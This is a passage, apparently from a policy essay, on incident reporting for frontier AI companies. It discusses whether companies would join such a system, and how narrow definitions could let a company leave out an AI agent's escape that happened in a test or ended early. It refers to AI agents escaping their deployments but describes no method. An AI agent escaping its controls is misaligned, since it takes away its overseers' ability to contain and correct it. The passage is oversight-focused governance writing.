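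Companies might not take part. When American railroads copied the aviation system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI companies could also stay out, because they compete intensely and dislike sharing technical details. They could at least exchange reports with one another before any official system is ready. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats such continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments as separate from formal notification.

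Reporting rules would need to define incidents carefully. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies then stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. An AI company could similarly leave out any escape that happened in a test or ended before reaching another organization. The reports would also have to state how many agents were running, with which safeguards, and how hard the company had looked for escapes. Without that information, a forecaster who reads about six more incidents can't tell whether agents are escaping more often or the company is just noticing more escapes.
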